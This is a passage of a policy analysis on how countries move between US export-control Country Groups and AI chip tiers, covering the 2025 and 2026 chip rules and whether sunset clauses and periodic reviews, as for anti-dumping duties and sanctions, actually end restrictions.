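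The columns cover different concerns, so a country can be in several at once. South Sudan is in Group B but also in D:5, because it is under an arms embargo. Israel is in A:6, a favoured column, and in D:2, D:3 and D:4. A country can therefore be promoted by being added to a favourable column, removed from an unfavourable one, or both.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendments to Country Groups for Russia and Yemen* (2020), exporters normally start with the Commerce Country Chart, which is separate from the Country Groups. The chart shows whether an item needs a licence for a given destination. If the item needs one, the Country Groups help determine whether an exception applies and how strictly officials will review an application.

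The regulations include a worked example of exporting a $10,000 item that the United States controls for national security reasons. In August 2018, BIS changed the example's destination from India to Chad (Federal Register, 2018). A shipment to Chad needs a licence. The item is too expensive for the low-value exception, but its category allows another exception for Group B countries, which include Chad. The exporter can therefore ship without applying for a licence if the sale meets that exception's conditions. The chart no longer requires a licence for India, so an exporter selling the item there doesn't need an exception.

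Vietnam is in D:1 and outside Group B, so an exporter selling the same item there would normally have to apply for a license. Officials would approve the sale if they judged that the item was for civilian use or would not significantly strengthen Vietnam's military.

Membership of A:5 matters most for sensitive items that still need a licence. Strategic Trade Authorization lets exporters send many of these to A:5 countries without applying for one, if they meet certain conditions and keep records, but it does not cover missile technology. Officials generally refuse licences for military items going to D:5 countries.

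BIS expected about 50 fewer licence applications a year when the United Arab Emirates entered A:5, because exporters would no longer need some licences. It expected 100 more a year when Cambodia left D:5, because exporters would have a better chance of getting a licence.

### Who decides

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department must consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments in running the controls. The published rules include BIS's reasons for moving a country but not the other departments' advice. Section 1762 of the Act exempts these rules from the usual requirements for advance notice, public comment and a delay before they take effect. The rule promoting the Emirates took effect on 10 July 2026, four days before the Federal Register printed it.

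The State Department, rather than BIS, decides which countries are under an arms embargo, and its list overrides the D:5 column if the two differ. The Secretary of State also designates state sponsors of terrorism, the countries in E:1. One route off that list under the Act requires the President to certify to Congress that the government has not supported international terrorism for six months and has promised not to do so in future. This is the closest the system comes to a graduation path, but it applies only to E:1.

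No government has a formal right to a decision on its country's group, although companies can have a similar right over their own access. According to the regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a company in the Emirates can ask BIS to approve it for licence-free access to certain goods, and the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days.

BIS sometimes reviews placements on its own initiative. In February 2020 it said it was conducting a "comprehensive review" of all the Country Groups, and it moved Russia and Yemen as the first result. But it set no timetable for repeating the review.

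Cyprus has come closer to reviewable placement under the State Department's separate arms-export rules, because its arrangement has both criteria and an end date. The department suspended the arms embargo on Cyprus from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026, continuing a policy of temporary suspensions. WorldECR's *US suspends arms embargo on Cyprus for one year* (2025) reports that the Secretary of State certified that Cyprus had met Congress's two conditions, which were cooperating on anti-money-laundering reforms and keeping Russian military vessels out of its ports. The end date works against Cyprus, since the embargo returns if the suspension isn't renewed.

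### How India reached A:5

India moved from A:6 to A:5 on 3 August 2018, becoming the 37th country in that group. It had joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. Members of these regimes undertake to control broadly the same sensitive exports. When BIS announced the move, it cited these three memberships and the United States' 2016 recognition of India as a "Major Defense Partner".

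The move followed several smaller steps. The United States had removed Indian defence and space organisations from the Entity List, which lists foreign organisations subject to extra licence requirements. In January 2017 BIS adopted a policy of generally approving licences for items controlled only for national security or regional stability reasons (Baker McKenzie, *US BIS Implements Additional Phase of India-U.S. Export Control Cooperation*, 2017). In early 2018 BIS lifted a licence requirement for a class of chemical and biological items (*Exporting to India is Getting Easier*, 2018).

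The August rule removed another licence requirement, the one for the less sensitive class of national security items in the example above. According to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Elevates India to Strategic Trade Authorization Tier 1 Status* (2018), it also opened the broad version of Strategic Trade Authorization to India, which had mainly served NATO countries and other close allies such as Japan and Australia. Exporters no longer had to file certain electronic records for crime-control and regional stability items.

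The chart still required licences to export missile technology, nuclear-related items and the more sensitive national security items to India, although exporters could use the new exception for many of these. India also stayed out of A:4 because it was not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, although the group's 2008 waiver had allowed civil nuclear trade with India. The group admits members by consensus, and China has opposed India's entry while India remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

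India had therefore done much to earn its move to A:5, but it had not followed a published path, because BIS never said that membership in three regimes would be enough. The United States also helped India qualify by supporting its entry to the regimes, and another country could not count on the same help.

### Other moves, up and down

| Date | Country | Change | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
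| February 2020 | Russia | Out of A:2 and A:4, into D:2 and D:4 | Diversion and refusal of American checks |
| December 2020 | Hong Kong | Lost its separate status from mainland China | Loss of autonomy, risk of diversion |
| December 2020 | Ukraine | D:1 to B | Regime membership, compatible policies |
| December 2021 | Cambodia | Into D:5 | Chinese military influence, corruption, human rights abuses |
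| March 2024 | Nicaragua | Out of B, into D:5 | Repression, security ties with Russia |
| November 2025 | Cambodia | Out of D:5 | Pursuit of peace, defence cooperation, action against crime |
| July 2026 | United Arab Emirates | Out of D:3 and D:4, into A:5 | Military and commercial partnership, better export controls |

Hong Kong lost its favourable treatment because of new Chinese security measures. The United States said that these measures "fundamentally undermine Hong Kong's autonomy" and increased the risk that sensitive goods would reach unauthorised users in mainland China, according to Crowell & Moring's *Recent Changes to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021). Hong Kong's own customs officers could have done little to prevent the change.

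Cambodia entered and left Country Group D:5 for different reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited Chinese military influence, corruption and human rights abuses when it tightened controls in 2021. The State Department lifted the embargo in November 2025 for Cambodia's "diligent pursuit of peace and security", including renewed defence cooperation with the United States and work against transnational crime. That explanation, given in the Bureau's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026), mentioned neither corruption nor human rights. The reasons given in 2021 were therefore not a reliable list of conditions for leaving the group.

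Cambodia's release was also only partial, because it remains in D:1. It left D:5 in practice as soon as the State Department changed its list, but BIS did not delete the D:5 entry from its own table until February 2026.

The Emirates gained much more. Before the move, for example, an exporter could not use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone subject to missile technology controls at a trade fair there. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives several reasons for the promotion, including help against Iran and over $1 trillion of investment in the United States. It also describes the Emirates as a regional leader in controlling strategic trade. But even with the A:5 placement, Strategic Trade Authorization is available only for government agencies and approved companies.

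Syria shows that access can change while a country stays in the same group. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) relaxed its controls on civilian trade with Syria in September 2025, but Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Syria* notes that the country remained in Country Group E:1. In July 2026 President Trump announced that he would end Syria's 1979 designation as a state sponsor of terrorism. The Congressional Research Service's *Syria’s State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* (2026) notes that the administration gave Congress the required 45 days' notice. The State Department ended the designation on 24 August, but Steptoe's *US Rescinds Syria’s State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* reported that some matching changes to the export regulations were still to come.

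### What predicts a move?

Whether a country is in D:5 depends on whether it is under an arms embargo, because the State Department's list controls that column. On the day it promoted India, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2018) also tightened controls on South Sudan to match a State Department embargo. The list does not explain why the State Department imposes or lifts an embargo.

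Regime membership is a weaker guide to a country's group than India's case suggests. Thompson Hine's *BIS Amends Country Groups for Ukraine, Mexico and Cyprus* (2020) notes that Ukraine belongs to all four regimes. Ukraine is nonetheless in neither A:5 nor A:6. Mexico and India each belong to three regimes, but Mexico is in A:6 and India is in A:5. The United Arab Emirates belongs to none but is in A:5. The United States removed Russia from A:2 and A:4 while Russia was still a member of the regimes those columns represent.

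Strategic alignment explains these cases better. India and the Emirates were both Major Defense Partners, Cambodia had renewed defence cooperation, and the new Syrian government had replaced one that Washington had opposed for decades. The demotions of Russia, Cambodia and Nicaragua all involved security disputes with the United States or ties to its rivals. Still, an observer can find signs of alignment after almost any promotion, so these few cases are weak evidence. Alignment also isn't enough to remove a country from every D column, since Israel and Taiwan are close American partners but remain in some.

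A country's cooperation with inspectors may also affect its group, separately from its alliances. BIS complained that Russia would not allow checks on buyers before licensing or on goods after delivery. In the Emirates, by contrast, BIS has an export control officer and works with the local authorities to monitor trade. A government can change its cooperation with inspectors more easily than its alliances, but two cases are too few to show how much cooperation affects placement.

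### The argument over discretion

Officials have good reasons to want discretion. They may have secret intelligence that controlled goods are being diverted through a country's ports, even though its laws satisfy every published test. They may also need to act before buyers can stockpile. But discretion does not guarantee speed. BIS removed Hong Kong's separate status more than five months after the President ordered the change. The need for speed is also a better argument for discretion in demoting countries than in promoting them, because a promotion can usually wait while officials check the country's evidence.

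The drawback is that a state cannot tell what would earn it promotion. In the American chip rule of November 2026, Washington warns that it may downgrade countries that tolerate evasion, but the Country Group rules contain no promise to upgrade countries that prevent it. Because BIS lists foreign investment among its reasons for promoting the Emirates, other governments may also conclude that buying influence is more likely to earn promotion than inspecting cargo.

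Vietnam has tried several ways to change groups. It upgraded its partnership with the United States in 2023, and in October 2025 it adopted a decree creating a comprehensive system of strategic trade controls, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam*. The following February its leader, To Lam, visited Washington, where the two sides signed memorandums worth $37.2 billion, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Vietnam Eyes Strategic Tech Leap* (2026). Vietnam's government then said that Trump had promised to tell officials to remove the country from the restricted list soon, as The Star's *Trump to remove Vietnam from restricted tech list, says Hanoi* (2026) reports.

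In June Vietnam was still asking to be removed from country groups D:1 and D:3, according to Sputnik Việt Nam's *Việt Nam muốn Mỹ chấm dứt điều tra Mục 301* (2026). Without published criteria or a deadline for a decision, Vietnam could not reliably tell whether it had failed to meet a condition or was waiting for paperwork.

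## Could a country move up under the US AI chip rules of 2025 and 2026?

Neither the January 2025 rule nor the November 2026 rule that replaced it set out how a country could join the favoured group. The first offered smaller gains, mostly to companies. The second provides for adding countries to a restricted list, but its summary includes no way off that list. In the period between the two rules, the United Arab Emirates negotiated far more access than the 2025 rule would have given it.

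### Three groups and two loose tests

The diffusion rule of January 2025 required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists 18 partners whose companies could generally buy the chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The partners were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan.

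Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), including China and Russia, were in the bottom tier. Officials would by default refuse any application from these places or from companies headquartered there. All remaining countries were in the middle tier, with a capped allocation for 2025 to 2027.

According to BIS, the 18 partners met two criteria: their governments had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the countries had "an ecosystem that will enable and encourage firms" to use advanced AI for the shared security and foreign-policy interests of the United States and its allies.

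BIS set no threshold for either test. It did not explain which one India, Poland or Singapore had failed, or promise to add a country that later passed both. It also stated the second test inconsistently. Six pages later, where BIS justifies using the same 18 partners for its controls on AI models, it requires the ecosystem to encourage uses with "significant economic benefits" and no longer mentions shared security interests. A government trying to qualify would not have known whether to present evidence of its defence cooperation or of its start-ups.

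Countries' placements are also hard to derive from the published tests. India had been in the favoured export group A:5 since 2018, but it was in the middle group for chips. Ten EU members were on the favoured list for chips and 17 were not, although all 27 apply the same EU regulation on dual-use exports and goods move between them without customs checks. Enforcement varies among members, and officials may have had intelligence about particular ports or companies. But Poland could not have learned from the published tests what it needed to fix.

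### From TPP to 50,000 chips

The caps were measured in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip performance in US export rules. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. If the result differs between number formats, the highest result counts.

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The diffusion rule capped each middle-group country at 790 million TPP through 2027, so a country could install chips equal to about 50,000 H100s (790,000,000 ÷ 15,800) under ordinary licences. BIS would presume approval until licences for that country reached the cap, and then refuse further applications.

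Every country got the same figure regardless of population, which worked out to one H100 for every eight people in Iceland and one for every 29,000 in India.

| Route | Who shared the limit | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | One buyer | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 a year |
| Ordinary licences | All other buyers in a country | 790 million through 2027 | 50,000 |
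| Licences after government assurances | All other buyers in a country | Up to 1,580 million through 2027 | Up to 100,000 |
| National validated end user | One approved company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

Small orders did not count against the national cap, so 30 universities buying 1,700 chips each could have imported about 50,000 chips beyond the cap in a single year. Smugglers could have used the same exemption by ordering through shell companies.

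### Two partial ways up

A government could raise its country's cap by giving the United States assurances that it would protect advanced chips in line with American security interests. If the United States found the assurances adequate, BIS would put the country on a second published list and could up to double its allocation. That list was empty when the rule came out and still empty when the United States abandoned the rule four months later.

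The route's terms were vague, though four months is too short to show that it would have failed. BIS did not publish a model agreement or a deadline for judging an offer. The State and Commerce Departments could open talks themselves, or a company could start the process by asking for extra chips in its licence application and naming foreign officials for the US government to contact. BIS described no way for the foreign government itself to apply. A country that succeeded would still have been in the middle group, with twice the chips but without the licence-free access that Norway had.

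The other way up was for companies, through the "validated end user" scheme. BIS approves a data-centre owner in advance, so that suppliers can ship to it without a separate licence each time. BIS opened the scheme to data centres in October 2024, and the diffusion rule split it in two.

Companies based in the middle group could apply for national status, country by country. They had to agree to security measures and disclose their dealings with governments and militaries in the barred group, and several departments would review each application. By 2027 one approved company could have installed 320,000 H100-equivalents in one country, more than six times the whole country's ordinary cap, and its chips would not have counted against that cap. The company's allowance rose every quarter until 2027, and BIS set it to trail by about a year the size of the computing clusters it expected the most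 advanced models to need. The national cap was a single figure for three years, so it would have shrunk relative to those clusters.

Companies based in the United States or one of the 18 partners could apply for universal status, which let them build in most of the world under a single approval. They could place no more than 25% of their computing power outside the favoured countries, including no more than 7% in any one country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A company with two million H100-equivalents could have put 140,000 of them in Malaysia, nearly three times Malaysia's own cap.

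These company routes were closer to a graduation path than anything the rule offered states, because applicants knew what information to submit and what they would gain. But a company's success did not change its country's placement. Even if Malaysia had had ten approved data centres, a Malaysian university that wanted 5,000 chips of its own would still have had to compete for a share of the 50,000.

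Under the rule, BIS and the State, Energy and Defense Departments were also to reconsider the allocations every year and set figures for the period after 2027, but they did not commit to reviewing which countries belonged in which group. The year 2027 was not a sunset date for the middle group, because the licensing policies would continue unless BIS changed the regulations.

### For and against the middle group

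On the day BIS released the rule, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned about its limits on some member states and argued that selling chips to the whole EU without restriction was in America's own interest. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in February 2025 that customers in middle-group countries such as Switzerland, Poland and India now doubted they could rely on American supply, and that they would look elsewhere. He wanted to drop the country caps and keep the security standards for data centres. Microsoft had an obvious commercial interest in selling to those customers, but his proposal would still have kept a test that a well-run data centre could pass.

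Defenders of the rule thought the middle group had lost less than its members claimed. Few of those countries had close to 50,000 H100s in early 2025, and people there could still use the best American models over the internet, because the rule put no new limits on that. A published cap was arguably also better than waiting months for officials to decide on each large order, as the Emirates had done.

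Some defenders of the rule also wanted a better path. The AI company Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025 but proposed letting middle-group countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements between governments. It also wanted to lower the limit on small orders, which it thought smugglers could exploit. Anthropic competes with developers in China, so it had its own reasons to favour tight controls. But its proposal, like Microsoft's, would have tied access more closely to security that the buyer could demonstrate.

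The complaint about status had some effect in Washington. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It cited the burden on American companies and the harm to relations with dozens of countries that the rule would have downgraded to "second-tier status". A new administration that wanted to sell more chips might have dropped its predecessor's rule anyway, but the announcement shows that officials considered other countries' resentment a respectable reason for doing so.

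### Access by negotiation

The Trump administration turned to individual deals. During the president's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced an AI campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The diffusion rule's basic cap would have allowed the country 50,000 over three years.

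The actual approvals came more slowly and were smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. A GB300 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so either approval alone exceeded the basic national cap.

A deal can be tailored to the country concerned. Whether the buyer's country is a close partner or a doubtful one, officials can ask for specific inspections, start with a small shipment and hold back the rest until they have seen how the buyer behaves. However, both security and investment counted in the Emirates' favour. A poorer country such as Kenya could copy G42's security arrangements but could not match the Emirates' sovereign wealth funds.

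### China's chips, case by case

China gained some access without leaving the barred group. Before January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security had a default policy of refusing applications to export advanced chips there. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau.

The January rule covers Nvidia's H200, equivalent chips and weaker ones, provided they were already on sale in the United States. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. An exporter must certify that American buyers have enough supply, that making chips for China will not use up factory capacity needed for those buyers, and that the recipient has adequate security procedures. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Exports of a product to China cannot exceed half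 the volume of that product sold to American customers.

Case-by-case review does not guarantee approval, and the policy still excluded the newest chips. These conditions apply to exporters, buyers and chips, and none requires the Chinese government to do anything. The policy changed because the United States revised its judgement about which chips were safe to sell. A state in a restricted tier can therefore gain access because the supplier has changed what it will sell, just as Singapore later lost access without any announced change in its own laws.

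### The November 2026 rule

BIS's next rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, deals first with remote access. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that could not import certain chips could therefore lawfully rent time on them in another country.

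Suppliers now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100-equivalents) to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt.

The second part sorts countries. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites these countries' "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in one passage and an "unacceptable" risk in another. These are different standards, since a risk can be above average and still acceptable, and BIS does not give a number for either.

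The licence requirement does not apply to chips for companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. If an American cloud company and a Malaysian one built similar data centres in Johor, the American company could receive its chips without a licence and the Malaysian one could not, even if its security were better. The exemption allows exports to the region to continue and leaves the chips with owners that American authorities can reach more easily. However, a local company can gain the exemption only if an American company buys it.

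The Commerce Secretary can add any country after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule's summary gives no criteria for adding a country beyond the general concern about diversion. It contains no exit test for the five countries, no date for reviewing their placement and no procedure for removing one. Its only dates are for the rule taking effect and for public comments.

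The summary is more specific about how a country could move down. If BIS finds that a country tolerates evasion, the possible consequences include import restrictions, new licence requirements and "downgrading the country's status in the U.S. export control regime". The summary does not define toleration, so a government that inspects data centres but misses a smuggling ring could reasonably worry about being accused of it.

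An affected government may also not know whom to persuade. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the list and receives the comments, but the officials who chose the five countries may work elsewhere. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council ("super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI).

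The same rule formally rescinded the diffusion rule, but Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls over foreign-made chips produced with American technology. BIS also restored its older licence requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. These cover Vietnam, which is still in D:1. The Emirates left D:4 in July and are not among the five, so exporters apparently no longer need a licence merely because a shipment is going there. Three years earlier the reverse was true, and exporters needed licences for the Emirates but not for Singapore.

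### How the five were chosen, and how they replied

The rule followed reports about Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Ang describes allegations that the company channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

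If the allegations are true, they justify closer checks on Singapore and its neighbours. But smuggling chips into China is different from renting them to a Chinese customer from a data centre in Malaysia, which was generally lawful under BIS's published opinions until November. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable". A host government could fairly object to being judged on business that Washington had allowed.

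None of the replies that Ang reports took up that objection. Singapore's government called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws. It was discussing the details with American authorities and the likely effects with local companies. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its effects on operations and investment, including in data centres.

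Two of the governments had begun to act before the rule appeared. Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November that it was working with customs officers to find out whether imported chips had been re-exported and, if so, whether legally. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided a Megaspeed subsidiary as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI. They found unused server racks without the expected chips, which suggested that nobody had ever installed the chips there.

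The empty racks support the American claim that chips were being diverted, but the raid that found them also suggests that Indonesia was willing to look. If BIS counts only the diversion, a government that searches hard may look worse than one that does not search. Indonesia could still cite its cooperation in private talks, but BIS has not said how much weight it would give this.

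## Do sunset clauses and periodic reviews actually end restrictions?

An end date on the November 2026 chip rule would help Singapore only if American officials let the rule expire. Anti-dumping duties have had a five-year end date since 1995, but governments usually renew them when a domestic producer asks. The duties that do expire are often ones that no producer asked to keep.

### The five-year rule

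Article 11.3 of the WTO's *Agreement on Implementation of Article VI* sets a five-year limit on anti-dumping duties. To keep a duty longer, a government must start a review before the deadline and find that dumping and injury would be likely to continue or recur without the duty. It can renew the duty this way every five years, indefinitely.

A term can last longer than five years because the duty stays in force during the review, which can take a year. The EU's duty on Chinese tungsten carbide, a hard material used in cutting tools, began with an investigation opened in December 1988. According to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *European Union* (2026), the EU renewed the duty for five years in June 2017 and again in August 2023, more than six years later. Governments can also disagree about when a new term starts. Vinti, in *Duration of the Dumping Duty Liability and Sunset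 Reviews*, finds that South Africa's authority has changed its position on this more than once.

In the United States, the Commerce Department opens each review with a public notice. If no domestic producer says within 15 days that it will take part, Commerce revokes the duty, according to PolicyRisk, which summarises federal notices. If one does, Commerce predicts whether dumping would recur, and the independent US International Trade Commission (USITC) predicts whether injury would recur. The duty continues only if both agencies expect a recurrence. When too few companies respond, the USITC can decide without a hearing, usually within 150 days instead of 360.

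Predicting whether dumping will recur is difficult because the duty has been influencing exporters for five years. An exporter that has stopped dumping may have changed its pricing for good, or it may be waiting for the duty to end. The US Commerce Department's 1998 policy bulletin largely resolves this uncertainty against exporters. The department normally expects dumping to recur if exporters kept dumping after the duty began, stopped exporting to the United States, or stopped dumping but sold much less. To avoid that finding, an exporter therefore normally has to stop dumping and maintain its sales while paying the duty. *United States – Sunset Reviews of Anti-Dumping Measures*, by Grossman and Wauters, discusses the charge that Commerce applies a mechanical formula.

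Yearly reviews had found no dumping by the main Mexican producer of steel pipe for oil wells, but the US Commerce Department still predicted that dumping would recur, and the anti-dumping duty continued, as Bown and Wauters describe in *United States – Anti-Dumping Measures on Oil Country Tubular Goods*. The USITC ended the duty at the next review, in 2007. Davey, commenting on their paper, doubts that anyone could satisfactorily assess the likelihood of recurrence.

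### How often duties end

In *Can the US Dump Antidumping?*, Moore (2004) counted the results of American reviews of 306 duties between 1998 and 2002. No producer defended 75 of the duties, so these ended automatically. Producers contested the end of the other 231, and the authorities continued 172 (74%). The USITC revoked the remaining 59, and Commerce revoked none.

Most of the contested duties were older than the five-year rule, and some dated from the 1970s. The authorities continued 30 of the 32 contested duties that the United States had imposed since 1995. The rule ended some very old duties in its first years but had little effect on contested duties imposed under it.

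Foreign companies had a better chance of getting a duty revoked if they took part in the USITC's review. Among the older duties, the USITC revoked 51 of 145 after a full review, but only 6 of the 54 that did not get one. Taking part in Commerce's review made no measurable difference, and exporters did not take part in about nine cases out of ten. Companies with a strong case are more willing to pay for lawyers, so participation probably explains only some of the difference at the USITC. Participation also seemed to help less with newer duties, since the USITC revoked only 2 of 24 after full reviews.

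The rule had more effect elsewhere. *Anti-Dumping Sunset Reviews*, by de Melo, Cadot and Tumurchudur, studied a panel of countries that used anti-dumping duties between 1979 and 2005. It estimated that, before the WTO agreement, imposing 100 extra duties led to between zero and two extra revocations five years later. After the agreement, the estimate was 45. The paper also found that duties covered by the agreement did not last as long on average.

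Much of that change came from countries that were small or new users of anti-dumping duties. Another comparison suggested that compliance was at least partly voluntary, so some of these governments might have ended duties sooner even without the rule. The study is consistent with Moore's because it counts all revocations across many countries, including uncontested ones, while Moore's 74% covers contested duties in one country that uses them heavily.

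Large users of anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties now end very few of them through reviews. In 2023 the USITC completed 116 reviews of these duties, and 115 of the duties continued, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Enforcement Efforts Saw Mixed Results in 2023*. On 20 November 2026 the USITC (2026) found that duties on steel nails from five countries, including Malaysia and Vietnam, should continue. The Commerce Department had 844 anti-dumping and anti-subsidy orders in force in September 2026, according to its *U.S. Antidumping and Countervailing Duties*.

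The EU used to end duties more often after review. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank that criticises these duties, counted 36 revocations in 82 EU reviews begun between 1998 and 2004, and 40 in 85 Canadian ones. From 2020 to 2024, EU reviews confirmed 74 measures and ended two, according to figures in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). The newer figures include anti-subsidy duties, and the two sources may count cases differently, but these differences probably don't explain the fall in the EU's revocation rate from 44% to 3%.

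A few EU duties still end because nobody asks for a review. The European Commission's *43rd Annual Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2025) records two such cases and 11 renewals in 2024. Producers who want a review must supply evidence that dumping and harm would continue, according to MLex's *EU tariffs on cold-rolled flat products set to expire in September* (2025).

Even when a duty ends, trade may not recover. *The Enforcement and Revocation Dynamics of Five-Year Reviews in Agricultural Trade* (Chen and Steinbach, 2025) examines American food and farm imports from 1998 to 2019 and finds no clear change in imports from revocation itself, although imports rose more when the duty removed had been larger. Buyers who have spent five or ten years with other suppliers may have little reason to switch back.

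### How long a renewable measure lasts

Suppose that each review continues a measure with probability *p*. The measure is certain to last its first term of *T* years. It has a probability *p* of getting a second term, *p*² of getting a third, and so on, so its expected life is

*T*(1 + *p* + *p*² + …) = *T*/(1 − *p*)

With five-year terms and *p* = 0.8, a measure's expected life is 5/0.2, or 25 years. About one measure in ten would last longer than 50 years.

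More frequent reviews do not help if each one is more likely to end in renewal. A measure that is reviewed every year and renewed 96% of the time has an expected life of 25 years.

| Record used to estimate *p* | Continued | Expected life with five-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| US duties, 1998–2002, including uncontested ones | 172 of 306 | 11 years |
| US duties, 1998–2002, contested only | 172 of 231 | 20 years |
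| Contested US duties imposed since 1995 | 30 of 32 | 80 years |
| EU reviews, 2020–24 | 74 of 76 | 190 years |
| USITC reviews, 2023 | 115 of 116 | 580 years |

Revocations are so rare that one more or one fewer changes the estimate greatly. With two revocations in 2023 instead of one, the last figure would be 290 years rather than 580, so it isn't a realistic forecast of how long a duty on steel nails will last.

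The formula also wrongly assumes that *p* is the same for every measure and at every review. Measures with weak support end early, so those that remain are harder to end. Suppose half of a country's duties have a 50% chance of surviving each review and the other half have a 95% chance. The first review would continue 72.5% of the duties, so the formula would give an average life of 18 years. But the first group would last 10 years on average and the second 100, so the true average is 55 years.

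Other changes make old measures easier to end. The producers who asked for protection may close, merge or move their factories abroad, and customers may stop buying the product. This may be why the USITC ended more than a quarter of the contested duties from before 1995. Politics can also change *p* for every measure at once, so a high renewal rate under one government is poor evidence about a review under the next.

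### Emergencies, sanctions and a trade agreement

Many American sanctions depend on a national emergency that the president has declared. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president gives notice that it will continue. The president does not need anyone's consent or have to prove anything. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it for more than four decades.

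The Act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but Congress ignored this for most of the Act's history. The president can veto a resolution to end an emergency, so opponents may need two-thirds of both houses. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto.

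American export controls outlasted the sunset clause in their statute, which lapsed in August 2001. President George W. Bush declared an emergency to keep the regulations in force, and he and his successors renewed the emergency every year until 2018, when Congress passed a new statute with no end date.

The EU's economic sanctions on Russia are harder to renew, at least on paper. Imposed in 2014, they expire every six months unless every member state agrees to extend them. Any one government could therefore have ended them, yet by the end of 2025 the members had renewed them more than twenty times.

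The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used the opposite default. The United States and its European partners feared that if Iran broke the agreement, Russia or China would veto new UN sanctions. The Security Council therefore agreed in advance to a procedure that diplomats called "snapback". If a participant reported a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

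Britain, France and Germany reported on 28 August 2025 that Iran had breached its nuclear commitments. On 19 September, only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia and China needed nine votes to prevent their return, and the sanctions came back at the end of the month. But Russia, China and Iran called the step invalid, and a default rule cannot make governments enforce sanctions they refuse to recognise.

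The right to trigger snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025. The three European governments had offered to extend it if Iran gave inspectors access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. When the offer failed, they had to trigger snapback before the deadline or lose the right to do so. An end date on a threat can therefore make a government act sooner than it wants to.

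The US-Mexico-Canada trade agreement took effect in July 2020 and expires in 2036 unless all three governments agree to extend it. It set their first joint review for 1 July 2026, when unanimous consent would extend the agreement to 2042. If any government withholds consent, the agreement stays in force, but the three must review it every year until they agree to extend it or it expires.

President Trump said in December 2025 that he might let the agreement expire, but refusing to extend it would not end it for another ten years. Refusing would still give the United States some leverage, because a company deciding whether to build a car factory in Mexico cares a great deal about tariffs after 2036. Washington could use that uncertainty to ask for concessions every year. Mexico and Canada could also withhold consent, but their economies depend more on the agreement, so their threat would be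 less convincing.

### Why some reviews matter more than others

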